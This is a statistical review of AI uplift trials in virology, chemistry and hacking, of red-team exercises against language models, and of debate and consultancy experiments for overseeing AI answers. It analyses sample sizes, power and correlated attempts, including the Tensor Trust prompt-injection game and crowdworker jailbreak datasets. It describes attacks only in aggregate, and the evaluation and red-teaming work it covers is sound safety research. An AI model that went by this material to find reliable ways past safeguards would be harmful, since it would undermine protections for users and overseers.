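The benefit of AI, measured by unadjusted scores, differed between benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, average scores were 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, a 5.4-fold increase. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they were 10.4% and 41.3%, a fourfold increase. Scores on one programming task rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, while on another, nobody in either arm scored above zero.

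Zhang and colleagues do not state which statistical model produced the 4.16. They mention "adjusting for variability", which suggests a mixed-effects model but does not indicate which random effects it included. The interval may come from simulation or resampling, because on the log scale it extends slightly further above the estimate than below it, whereas the standard calculation gives equal distances. Neither the wording nor the interval shows whether the model let the benefit of AI vary between people and between questions.

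Correlation could make the size of the benefit considerably less certain, but it is very unlikely to explain the benefit away. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.245 on the log-odds scale, and so a minimum detectable odds ratio of about 2. If that standard error is right but is based on only ten people, the t distribution widens the interval to between 2.4 and 7.2. The standard error would have to be about 2.6 times as large for the result to stop being significant.

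The paper gives much more detail about a separate analysis of what participants wrote in their notes and answers. A language model that didn't know which arm a response came from labelled features such as confidence, confusion and error correction. For continuous measures such as word count, Zhang and colleagues fitted linear mixed models with these terms:

- an average for each combination of benchmark and arm
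- a random intercept for each participant
- a random slope for how AI affected each participant, which they dropped if the model failed
- a random intercept for each question

If these models still failed, they used ordinary regression with cluster-robust standard errors. For yes-or-no features, they started with a logistic mixed model and had three fallbacks: generalised estimating equations, logistic regression with clustered standard errors, and ridge regression, which pulls extreme estimates towards zero. None of the stated models lets the effect of AI vary between questions within a benchmark, so the intervals are better suited to claims about these questions than to claims about new questions.

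Some of the estimates for rare features are hard to believe. The models estimate that AI access raised the share of responses expressing gratitude by 45 percentage points, yet gratitude appeared at least once in only 10.4% of the 77 units in the AI condition. They also estimate a 39.5-point increase in feeling overwhelmed, although that label appeared at least once in 10.4% of the AI units and 20.6% of the control units. The two analyses weight the data differently, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps this large. Logistic models are often unstable when outcomes are rare. These estimates don't affect the accuracy result, but they are a good reason to publish the headline model in full.

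### The null result on the long virology task

AI users did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was Long-Form Virology, a written design exercise that took up to 13 hours. The average score on that exercise was 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a difference that was not significant.

This benchmark was a single task with about 15 participants, so each arm had seven or eight. The same people worked through its six parts in order, so the parts provide less data than six separate experiments would. AI users scored higher on the fourth part, lower on the second, third and fifth, and the same on the first.

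If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the effect of AI would run from −27 to +18 points, and the minimum detectable effect would be 31 points. If AI had raised the average on this task from 58% to 85%, as the headline odds ratio implies, a comparison of this size would have failed to detect the benefit about a third of the time.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI made no difference because everyone received the key scientific paper, so participants had to read rather than search for information. This is plausible, and it would mean the result shows less about people who must find the paper themselves. But a null result in a comparison this small doesn't need a special explanation. The instructions also accidentally omitted a requirement that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria on the last part, so the graders used the other seven.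 This should not favour either arm, since both had the same instructions, but it makes comparisons with AI working alone less reliable.

### Los Alamos and the case against power

The Los Alamos pilot recruited ten laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of work. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had the internet alone. Over three days, they tried to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, a harmless precursor of insulin, and those who failed could try again. The published record for each person gives these counts:

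| Outcome | AI plus internet (5 people) | Internet alone (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Test confirmed the protein | 3 | 2 |

For the last outcome, the difference is 20 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −32 to +60.

No realistic effect would have given this study 80% power. With five people per arm, a two-sided Fisher's exact test is significant only if the successes split 5 to 0, 5 to 1 or 4 to 0. If 40% of people succeed without AI, the study would have only a 34% chance of finding a significant benefit, even if everyone with AI succeeded. Power can reach 80% only if fewer than about 17% of people succeed without AI. Even if nobody could do the task without AI, AI would have to raise the success rate to about 83% for the study to have 80% power.

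The researchers accept that the study was too small for significance testing, but argue that statistical power is the wrong standard for this kind of work because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They add that regulators aren't waiting for a single yes-or-no answer. Regulators would rather have detailed records of how people use AI, where they make mistakes and how they respond to bad advice, and would give observations of behaviour as much weight as completion rates.

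The pilot shows the value of this approach. While developing the study, the researchers found that a version of ChatGPT with video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. They saw that the problem lay in how the model, the person and the machine interacted, which suggests a possible safeguard. A few observations are enough to show that such a failure happens. Existing records can also reveal failures. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the transcripts of Active Site's trial and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

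But description can't show how often a failure happens or whether AI helps on balance. The researchers call their results "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring", but with five people per arm, they are also consistent with no uplift or substantial harm. Variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them, and it doesn't make inference impossible. Whatever regulators are waiting for, a developer deciding whether to release a model faces something close to a yes-or-no choice.

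The researchers also propose a rule of thumb for sample size: the AI arm should have about 1/p people, where p is the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people, which they consider enough to detect a success rate of about 1%. But the chance of giving up has no necessary connection to the chance of succeeding. And even if each person has a 1% chance of succeeding, a sample of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one success, compared with 95% for a sample of 300.

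Their advice on choosing tasks is more useful to anyone planning a larger trial. They recommend procedures that few people can complete unaided, divided into segments that participants can start even if they failed the previous one. Such segments would avoid the linked tasks of Active Site's trial. In the pilot, experts helped participants who got stuck. That produced more observations, but it probably raised completion rates in both arms and hid some of the difference between them.

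### Anthropic's controlled trials

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it compared, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study the year before.

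If scores on a 100-point rubric had a standard deviation of 15 points, a trial of this size could reliably detect only gains of 20 points or more. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes trials of this type among its evidence. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the level of uplift that calls for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, and it released Opus 4 with those safeguards. This is a sensible way to use a small study, because having to rule out danger gives a company a reason to recruit more participants. If the company could wait for proof of danger, it would benefit from having too few.

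By 2026, Anthropic was testing biologists with doctorates. Its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which they spent up to 16 hours writing a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards, ten had the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders scored each protocol on a 96-point rubric and counted how many of 18 possible critical failures it contained. Any one of these would make the whole procedure fail.

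The average scores usually quoted, as fractions of the available points, are 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives 0.27 for a control group. The 0.37 and 0.27 may come from different control groups, because the card compares the new results with an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5, which had its own control group of 11.

Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet group. If the gain was 0.27 and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.43, and the minimum detectable effect would be 0.22. The trial is reasonable evidence that the model helped biologists like these with this one protocol.

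The differences between models are less certain. Protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Chance could easily explain why biologists did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, because comparing two groups of ten has a minimum detectable effect of 1.3 SD. Each model also had different users, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

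If Anthropic kept conditions the same across trials, it could combine control groups. Using all 17 control participants from the two trials would lower the minimum detectable effect for Mythos Preview from 1.5 to 1.1 SD. The control condition also needs a clear definition. In the same card, Anthropic says it measures uplift relative to tools available in 2023, but a control group using the internet in 2026 may find better information than those tools provided.

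Anthropic had set its benchmark for concern at an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures in the group with the model. The trial gives better evidence about whether that benchmark was met than about differences between models, because even the best protocol had two critical failures. But an average above the benchmark doesn't rule out a few dangerous people. If none of 12 biologists gets below two failures, the true share who could do so might still be as high as 22% (the one-sided 95% upper limit).

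Anthropic also ran the model five times without a human user, and those protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the protocols of biologists who used it. Zhang and colleagues found that AI alone often outperformed novices who had access to AI. On written tasks, then, the average user's result may understate what the model can contribute. Runs without a user need no recruitment, so a company could do many more than five, although experts would still have to grade them. Repeating them would measure how much the model's output varies, but not how much different people benefit.

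A chemistry trial in the June card for Claude Mythos 5 was even smaller. Seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the control group but gives no scores or statistical test with this result. With groups this small, a rank-based test would be significant only if the two groups' scores barely overlapped.

### Exercises with no control arm

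Several exercises that Anthropic describes as uplift trials have no control arm, so they can't measure uplift as defined here. In April, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write scenarios for a biological catastrophe. Graders judged that none of the scenarios was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. That result is compatible with up to 26% of similar people writing such a scenario.

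In June, five teams of three attempted a similar exercise with Mythos 5, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. If the teams were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%. All five teams chose the same main class of agent. They may have chosen it separately, but they all used the same model, so their results may provide less information than five independent attempts would.

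The exercise that Anthropic considered the strongest single sign of dangerous capability in Mythos 5 instead tested whether general biologists with AI could match specialists with AI. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed ways to protect a crop from disease. Three of the six teams included a plant disease specialist. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all the specialist teams, and Anthropic concluded that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

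If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five, so the result would be unsurprising. But a comparison of three teams with three could reliably detect only a difference of about 3 standard deviations. The exercise also had no teams without AI, so it can't show that specialists would have outperformed generalists without the model. Testing whether AI closes such a gap would take four arms: specialists and generalists, each with and without AI.

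Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher. Anthropic reports that graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and concludes that generalists "largely overcome the expertise gap". With only five teams, the minimum detectable difference is almost 4 standard deviations, so the graders' inability to reliably distinguish the work is weak evidence that the gap has closed.

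Participants and graders also estimated what would have happened without AI. In the first exercise, graders thought that the work teams did in 16 hours would have taken 40 to 95 working days. In the second, seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible. METR's trial of software developers showed that such estimates can be far from measured results. Including a few teams without AI would have provided a check on the estimates.

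Some recent biology research has no human participants. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether AI agents can recreate specialised biology software from limited public information. This measures the agents' own ability rather than uplift.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological evidence, urges the company to scale up its human-run evaluations. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment of risk. Running fewer trials could be an improvement if each were larger. Three trials with ten people per arm each have a minimum detectable effect of 1.3 SD, while a single trial with all 60 people would reduce that to about 0.7 SD.

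## Cyber uplift studies and red-team exercises

A hacking attempt is easier to score than a written biology plan, because a participant either gains control of the target computer or doesn't. A cyber trial can also fit into a day and needs no laboratory. But targets take time to build and hours to attack, and three published trials that compared people with and without AI used only two, three and eight tasks.

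### Meta's 2024 trial

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the Llama 3 405B model helped 62 Meta employees to hack. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical jobs but no such expertise. Everyone spent an hour attacking one practice machine with only a search engine, then an hour attacking another with the search engine and the model. Half of each group got the machines in the opposite order, so differences in their difficulty largely cancel. The researchers recorded how many of four successive phases each person completed.

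The novices completed 22% more phases with the model than without it (39 versus 32), but none completed all four phases on either machine. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. A log-rank test, which compares how quickly two groups reach an event and allows for people who run out of time, gave P values of 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts.

Even if the novices' 71 completed phases were independent, this test would have had 80% power only if the model almost doubled their completion rate. Assuming independence, a P of 0.34 corresponds to a completion rate about 1.25 times as high with the model (95% interval 0.8 to 2.0). Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their study could detect only large effects, but they also call the uplift "negligible", which is too strong when the data are compatible with a doubling.

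Each person contributed several phases and worked in both conditions, so the phases were not independent. A simpler analysis subtracts the number of phases each person achieved unaided from the number they achieved with the model. The average novice gained 0.23 phases. If these differences had a standard deviation of one phase, the confidence interval would run from −0.14 to 0.59, and the minimum detectable effect would be 0.52 phases, about half of what a novice achieved unaided.

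Participants always used the model second, so its effect is mixed up with practice from the first hour and with any tiredness or time pressure in the second. More participants would not have fixed this. The researchers could have randomised the order, as they did the machines, but the effects of using the model could then have carried over into the stage without it. Of the 85 people who signed up for a session, only 62 completed both stages, and the results leave out the rest.

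### Few targets, linked stages and a time limit

Each target has its own weaknesses. If a model can provide information about one of them, everyone who uses it gets the same help, so the benefit can differ a lot between targets. If an analyst estimates the benefit on each target separately and treats the targets as a sample, the 95% interval extends 2.4 standard errors either side of the average with eight targets, 4.3 with three, and 12.7 with two. Meta's trial could therefore show whether Llama helped people attack those two machines, but it could provide almost no evidence about hacking in general.

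Attacks also proceed in stages, and people can't attempt a stage until they have completed the one before. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses two simulated networks, one with 32 steps and one with seven. Statistically, these are two tasks, not 39. Small improvements at each step also compound. Someone with a 90% chance of passing each step completes all seven steps 48% of the time and all 32 steps 3% of the time. With a 95% chance per step, these figures rise to 70% and 19%.

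Comparing the arms at a late stage of an attack can mislead, even in a randomised trial, because only participants who completed the earlier stages reach it. If AI helps weaker participants through the first stage, the AI arm will have more weaker participants at the second, and AI can seem useless at that stage even when it helps. Starting some participants partway through the attack would give a fair comparison.

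The time limit causes a related problem. Wan and colleagues started timing each phase when the previous one ended, so someone slow at the first phase had less of the hour left for the second. This violates the log-rank test's assumption that running out of time is unrelated to how fast a person would have finished. Timing every checkpoint from the start of the session avoids this problem.

Averaging only finishers' times is worse. Suppose 30 people work without AI and five finish within the hour, taking 30 minutes on average. Among 30 similar people with AI, five finish in 25 minutes on average, and ten slower people, who would have run out of time without it, finish in 50. The finishers' average rises from 30 to 42 minutes, although AI made all 15 of them faster. Counting everyone who didn't finish as taking 60 minutes gives the right direction, a fall from 55 to 51 minutes.

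### The trials of 2025 and 2026

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the largest of the three trials, which RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three complete attacks. On the easiest, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with more technical skill. The estimates were generally not statistically significant.

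If half the participants were novices, and 30% of them could complete the easiest attack unaided, the trial would have had only about a 38% chance of detecting an 18-point gain among novices. Its minimum detectable effect for them would be 30 points. The evidence that novices benefit more, which Aguirre and colleagues describe as limited, is weaker still, because the 13-point difference between the two groups' gains would have a margin of error of about 30 points.

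The null result on the two harder attacks is more informative. Almost nobody completed them, with or without AI. If one person in each arm had succeeded, the interval for the difference would be roughly −6 to +6 points, which is narrow enough to rule out a large gain in the share of people who succeed. This result applies to the models as the public could use them, because half the AI users had requests refused.

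Novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without it, counting only those who completed a challenge. The novices' gains were largest on the first questions in each attack, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave people the basic skills and motivation to continue. That is plausible, but fewer people reached the later questions, so the trial provides less evidence about gains on those questions.

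In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied 38 novices who made 101 attempts at eight simpler tasks, either with code from language models or with the internet alone. People with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis estimated the effect on each task and then combined the eight estimates. It gave a 59% chance that a random person with the code would outperform a random person without it (interval 46% to 72%). This interval includes the 50% expected if the code made no difference.

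The second analysis is closer to a claim about new tasks, and Che and colleagues attribute its null result to the study having only eight tasks. The group with the code did better on seven of the eight. If the tasks were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, 7% of the time. The evidence for some benefit on these tasks is fairly good, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The estimate of 0.88 steps is below the study's minimum detectable effect of 1.1, and statistically significant estimates from studies with low power tend to be too large.

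Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that may be regression to the mean. If people's scores on two tasks correlate at 0.4, those who did badly on the first will, on average, score 60% closer to the mean on the second, even without help. Ranking people on a separate baseline test is safer.

| Study | Units | Tasks | Analysis | Result | Minimum detectable effect |
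|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 31 novices and 31 experts, all in both conditions | 2 machines, 4 phases each | Log-rank test on phases | Novices +22% phases, experts −6%, neither significant | About +50% phases for novices |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people, half with AI | 3 attacks | Completion rates by skill group | Easiest attack: novices +18 points, technical participants +5 | About 22 points for everyone, 30 for novices |
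| Che and colleagues | 38 novices, 101 attempts | 8 | Steps completed, and effects combined across tasks | +0.88 steps, significant; combined effect not significant | 1.1 steps |

The minimum detectable effects for the first two trials depend on the values assumed above. The third trial's minimum detectable effect follows from its published interval.

Several other studies have no randomised control arm. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 people at a university hacking contest, all of whom could use an AI assistant. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a single novice, so it can't show how much people differ. In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a study of cyber defence, 80 people each made 40 decisions against an automated attacker. The paper correctly treats the participant, not the decision, as the experimental unit.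 But people chose which of two versions of the game to play, so the groups may have differed from the start.

A contest run by the training company Hack The Box had far more participants. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. A comparison of these two groups could detect a difference as small as about 0.27 standard deviations. Experienced teams gained most from AI and less-skilled teams did worse with it, the opposite of the pattern in the RAND trial. However, teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the less-skilled teams that used it may have differed in other ways from those that didn't.

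### When an agent can do the whole task

RAND's null result on the harder attacks was out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI agent Claude Code, running models available in April 2026, on the same challenges. It solved each one in under an hour with very little guidance, whereas people using the 2025 chatbots had almost always failed in up to eight hours. In December, Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had completed a UK AI Security Institute test that simulates a company's network.

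These tests have no human control arm, but they affect how an uplift trial should be designed. If 5% of novices succeed unaided and 90% succeed with an agent, a trial with seven people per arm has more than 90% power. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about which targets the agent can break into, so a trial should spend its budget on more varied targets. Sperisen and colleagues recommend including active defenders, which would make each target more realistic but more expensive.

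### Red-team attempts and the people who make them

In a red-team exercise, people try to get harmful output from a model, and researchers usually report the share of attempts that succeed. Some developers describe such exercises alongside uplift studies. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that tested safeguards rather than uplift, in which Amazon's security teams tried to use the model for malware and for finding vulnerabilities. The paper reports that the safeguards held up.

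For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues paid crowdworkers to attack language models of several sizes and types, and Anthropic released 38,961 of the attempts. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers made around 80% of them, an average of more than 600 each. Some workers repeatedly filled in the same template because they earned more by finishing tasks quickly. Hundreds of attempts from one template are close to a single idea, so a large red-team dataset can contain far fewer distinct attacks than attempts.

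Red-teamers also learn from each other. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guard an account with instructions to a language model and try to break into other accounts. The 3,244 players who attacked others made 415,644 attacks, an average of 128 each. Players could read every attack on their own account, and within a week they reused 10% of the successful ones and 0.7% of the failed ones. In 23% of the successful attacks that made the model grant access directly, someone else had used the same text against the attacker before the attacker first used it. Such copying makes successes less independent than failures.

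Red-teamers also get better with practice, and developers may fix weaknesses during the exercise. If everyone attacks model A in the first week and model B in the second, the measured difference between the models includes the effect of a week's practice. Each red-teamer should attack both models in random order, and the developer should freeze both until the exercise ends.

### Two thousand attempts by twenty people

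Suppose 20 people make 100 attempts each and 60 of the 2,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 3%. If any two attempts by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the success rate is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times what it would be if the attempts were independent. This factor is called the design effect. The 2,000 attempts then give as much information as about 183 independent ones. The 95% interval for the success rate is 1.3% to 6.6%, but treating the attempts as independent would give 2.3% to 3.8%.

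When the average success rate is 3%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that participants' individual success rates have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Most participants almost never succeed and a few succeed often, so the result depends heavily on how many of those few took part.

More attempts by the same 20 people would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would give only as much information as 200 independent attempts. Spreading the same 2,000 attempts over more people would help a lot.

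| People | Attempts each | Design effect | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% interval around 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 10.9 | 183 | 1.3% to 6.6% |
| 50 | 40 | 4.9 | 408 | 1.7% to 5.1% |
| 200 | 10 | 1.9 | 1,053 | 2.1% to 4.2% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.3% to 3.8% |

Now suppose a different 20 people make 2,000 attempts on a second model and succeed 5% of the time. Treating the attempts as independent gives a P-value of about 0.001, and the developer would announce that the first model is safer. Allowing for the correlation between attempts gives a P-value of about 0.33 and a confidence interval for the difference of −2 to 6 percentage points. For the comparison to have 80% power against a 3% baseline, the second model's true success rate would have to be about 10%, whereas the formula for independent attempts gives 4.7%.

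Having the same 20 people attack both models, 100 times each, is better and needs half as many people. If people's success rates on the two models correlate at 0.8, the interval narrows to between −0.2 and 4.2 points. The analyst can calculate each person's success rate on each model and compare the rates with a paired t-test.

Red-teamers usually all attack the same list of forbidden requests, so attempts at the same request are also correlated. According to a summary by Anthropic, workers in the 2022 exercise judged attacks about misinformation more successful than attacks about digital piracy. If the 2,000 attempts cover 20 requests equally, and attempts at the same request also have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect rises to 1 + 9.9 + 9.9 = 20.8 and the attempts provide only as much information as 96 independent ones. The second 9.9 drops out if the requests are treated as fixed,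 for example because the list is the developer's complete policy.

Shared methods can reduce the effective sample size even more. In the original example, each attempt has 1,900 others made by different people. If sharing methods creates a correlation of just 0.01 between attempts by different people, the design effect rises from 10.9 to 29.9, and the 2,000 attempts provide only as much information as about 67 independent ones. Grouping the data by person doesn't correct for this. Researchers can ask people to work separately, or record which method each attempt used and group by that as well.

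The problem is worse when a few people make most of the attempts, because their results dominate the average. Suppose that in Anthropic's dataset 50 workers made 623 attempts each and 250 made 31 each. With a correlation of 0.1, the 38,961 attempts are worth about 760 independent ones. Averaging the workers' individual success rates, which weights each worker equally, raises this to about 2,400. This average describes the typical worker, which is usually more useful than describing the typical attempt. Capping the number of attempts per person has much the same effect and costs less.

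### Average and worst case

An average success rate is the right measure for comparing two versions of a model, or for estimating how often ordinary users will get a harmful answer, but not when one success is enough. A person who finds a reliable way past the safeguards can publish it for everyone to use, so a single method that works every time may matter more than a 3% success rate spread over 20 people.

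The number of independent red-teamers limits what a search for such a method can show. If none of 20 people finds one, the share of similar people who could may still be as high as 14% (the one-sided 95% upper limit). If the 20 worked as five teams that shared everything, the limit for similar teams is 45%. An analyst who treated 2,000 failed attempts as independent would get a far more reassuring upper limit of 0.15% per attempt. If only 1% of red-teamers would discover a method, the chance that at least one of 20 finds it is 18%.

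The worst case found also depends on how many people looked. If each red-teamer has a 5% chance of finding a reliable method, an exercise with ten people will find one 40% of the time, and an exercise with 50 people 92% of the time. A developer that recruits fewer red-teamers will therefore tend to report that its model is safer. To compare exercises of different sizes, an analyst can repeatedly draw ten people at random from the larger one and count how often the group includes someone who succeeded.

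When an exercise does find working methods, the number found by only one person indicates how many remain undiscovered. Dividing it by the number of red-teamers estimates how many new methods the next person would find. If 20 people found 12 methods, and eight of those were each found by only one person, the estimate is 8/20 = 0.4, so two or three more people would probably find another. This assumes that people worked independently. If they shared what they found, most methods will appear to have several discoverers, and the search will look more complete than it is.

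## Experiments in which AI helps people judge AI output

In a separate group of experiments, researchers test whether people can tell when a model's answer is wrong, and whether AI help makes them better at it. Developers train models partly on human ratings, so a rater who misses a mistake may reward it. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which means supervising systems with more knowledge than their supervisors.

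A model can help by writing a critique that lists possible flaws in an answer. Models can also help through debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

### Judges as readers

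These experiments have almost exactly the same structure as a radiology reader study. Judges correspond to readers, questions to cases, the assistance to the imaging method, a wrong answer to a tumour, and a judge's stated confidence to a radiologist's rating. Judging a question usually takes minutes, so a study can include hundreds of them. With that many questions, the radiology formulas work well, whereas they become unreliable with five laboratory tasks.

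A judge who has read a debate can't later judge the same question unaided. Some researchers therefore have some judges answer a given question with help and others answer it without. Others record each judge's answer before and after the help. Comparing the two answers cancels out both the judge's ability and the question's difficulty, but people may change their answers just because they are asked twice. Researchers could measure this effect with a control group that answers twice without help.

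### Two null results from 2022

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Everyone could look at the story. In one condition they also saw quotations chosen to support each answer, and in another they saw the quotations plus a written argument for each answer.

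With the story alone, judges were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Quotations raised this to between 72% and 74%. Adding the arguments lowered it to between 68% and 72%.

The released data cover about 1,470 questions, with three judges per question in each condition. If the judgments were independent, the minimum detectable effect would be 2.6 percentage points. The paper compares percentages without modelling judges or questions as random effects, which makes its interval too narrow. Because every question appeared in every condition, this omits only the variation in how much the arguments help. If the effect varied with a standard deviation of 10 points between judges, 15 between questions and 5 between stories, the minimum detectable effect would rise to about 4 points. This is still small, and the study detected the benefit of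 quotations, so its null result is informative.

Real debaters answer each other, so the same team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. When they didn't abstain, judges were right 78% of the time after seeing the counter-arguments and 81% of the time without any arguments. When the researchers paid judges more to abstain if unsure, both figures were 83%.

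The analysis of variance treated judges as a random effect and questions as a fixed effect, and its degrees of freedom imply 13 judges. With that many judges, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.85 standard deviations of the judges' gains. If that standard deviation were 8 points, the minimum detectable effect would be about 7 points, and it would be larger for a claim about new questions. The study could have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected a gain of 10 points.

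In both experiments, the control group could consult the story and the relevant quotations. The results suggest that arguments add little to evidence people can check for themselves, but don't show how debate compares with a single adviser who may be lying.

### Chat, debate and consultancy

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested whether people could answer questions better just by talking with an unreliable model. They used "sandwiching", which means choosing tasks where the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. On a set of exam questions, people scored 57% alone and 75% with the model, while the model alone scored at most 66%. On reading questions with a five-minute limit, people scored 49% alone and 77% with the model.

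Each result comes from four people. The researchers dropped a fifth person from each group for being too good without help, which makes the remaining participants look more in need of it. The aided and unaided conditions also used different samples of 100 questions, so differences in difficulty don't cancel out. If the standard deviation were 30 points for question difficulty and 8 points for people's gains, the standard error would be about 6.5 points. Gains of 18 and 28 points would still be distinguishable from zero, although the interval for the exam questions would run from about 3 to 33.

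*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, mostly from a university debate team, as stand-ins for future AI systems. Judges saw only the parts of each story that the debaters quoted. They were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (P = 0.04).

That test assumes independent sessions, which Michael and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly true because several sessions shared a story and the same people took part repeatedly. A mixed model with random effects for judges gave P = 0.0487, but it had no term for questions or stories. A design effect of only 1.07 would raise the original P value above 0.05. With nearly three debates per story, a correlation of 0.05 within stories would be enough to do this, unless shared stories also made the two conditions more alike. The researchers found no sign that results varied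 less within stories than overall, but with about 54 stories, such a check could easily miss a correlation of 0.1.

They also tested GPT-4 as debater and consultant. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. This null result is weak evidence that the two methods work equally well, since the interval for the difference (debate minus consultancy) runs from about −15 to +11 percentage points and the minimum detectable effect is 18 points.

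Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a benefit with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their 21 judges, selected from 30, each received 47 questions. The judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Each question came from a different story, which removes one source of correlation. The p-value was 0.001 when judges read a finished transcript and 0.048 when they could ask questions along the way.

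The main text doesn't say whether those tests grouped judgments by judge or question. If the four versions of the experiment were the same size, about five judges answered each question in each version. If the advantage of debate varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the 10-point difference would rise from 3.4 to 4.5, and P would be about 0.03. The result for finished transcripts would probably still be statistically significant, but the result for interactive sessions is barely significant to begin with.

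### Newer studies with human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 judges to assess 121 factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. Half the judges held mainstream views about it and half were sceptical. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% in 448 debates and fell from 61% to 60% in 448 consultancies.

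The study's mixed models include a random effect for each judge but none for each claim. Adding one would widen the interval for a conclusion about claims in general, but only to a limited extent because the study used 121 claims. If the advantage of debate varied by 20 points between claims and 10 between judges, the 10-point difference in final accuracy would still have a P value of about 0.01. The evidence that debate "equalizes" the two groups of judges is much weaker. The odds ratio for that effect was 1.55, with an interval from 0.87 to 2.74, and the analysis could reliably detect only ratios of about 2.3 or larger.

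The most recent study is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which had 507 human judges and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Each person judged only one question about a scientific or technological development, which rules out correlation between a person's answers to different questions. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among the 92 people who read a debate on the question they had answered (P = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

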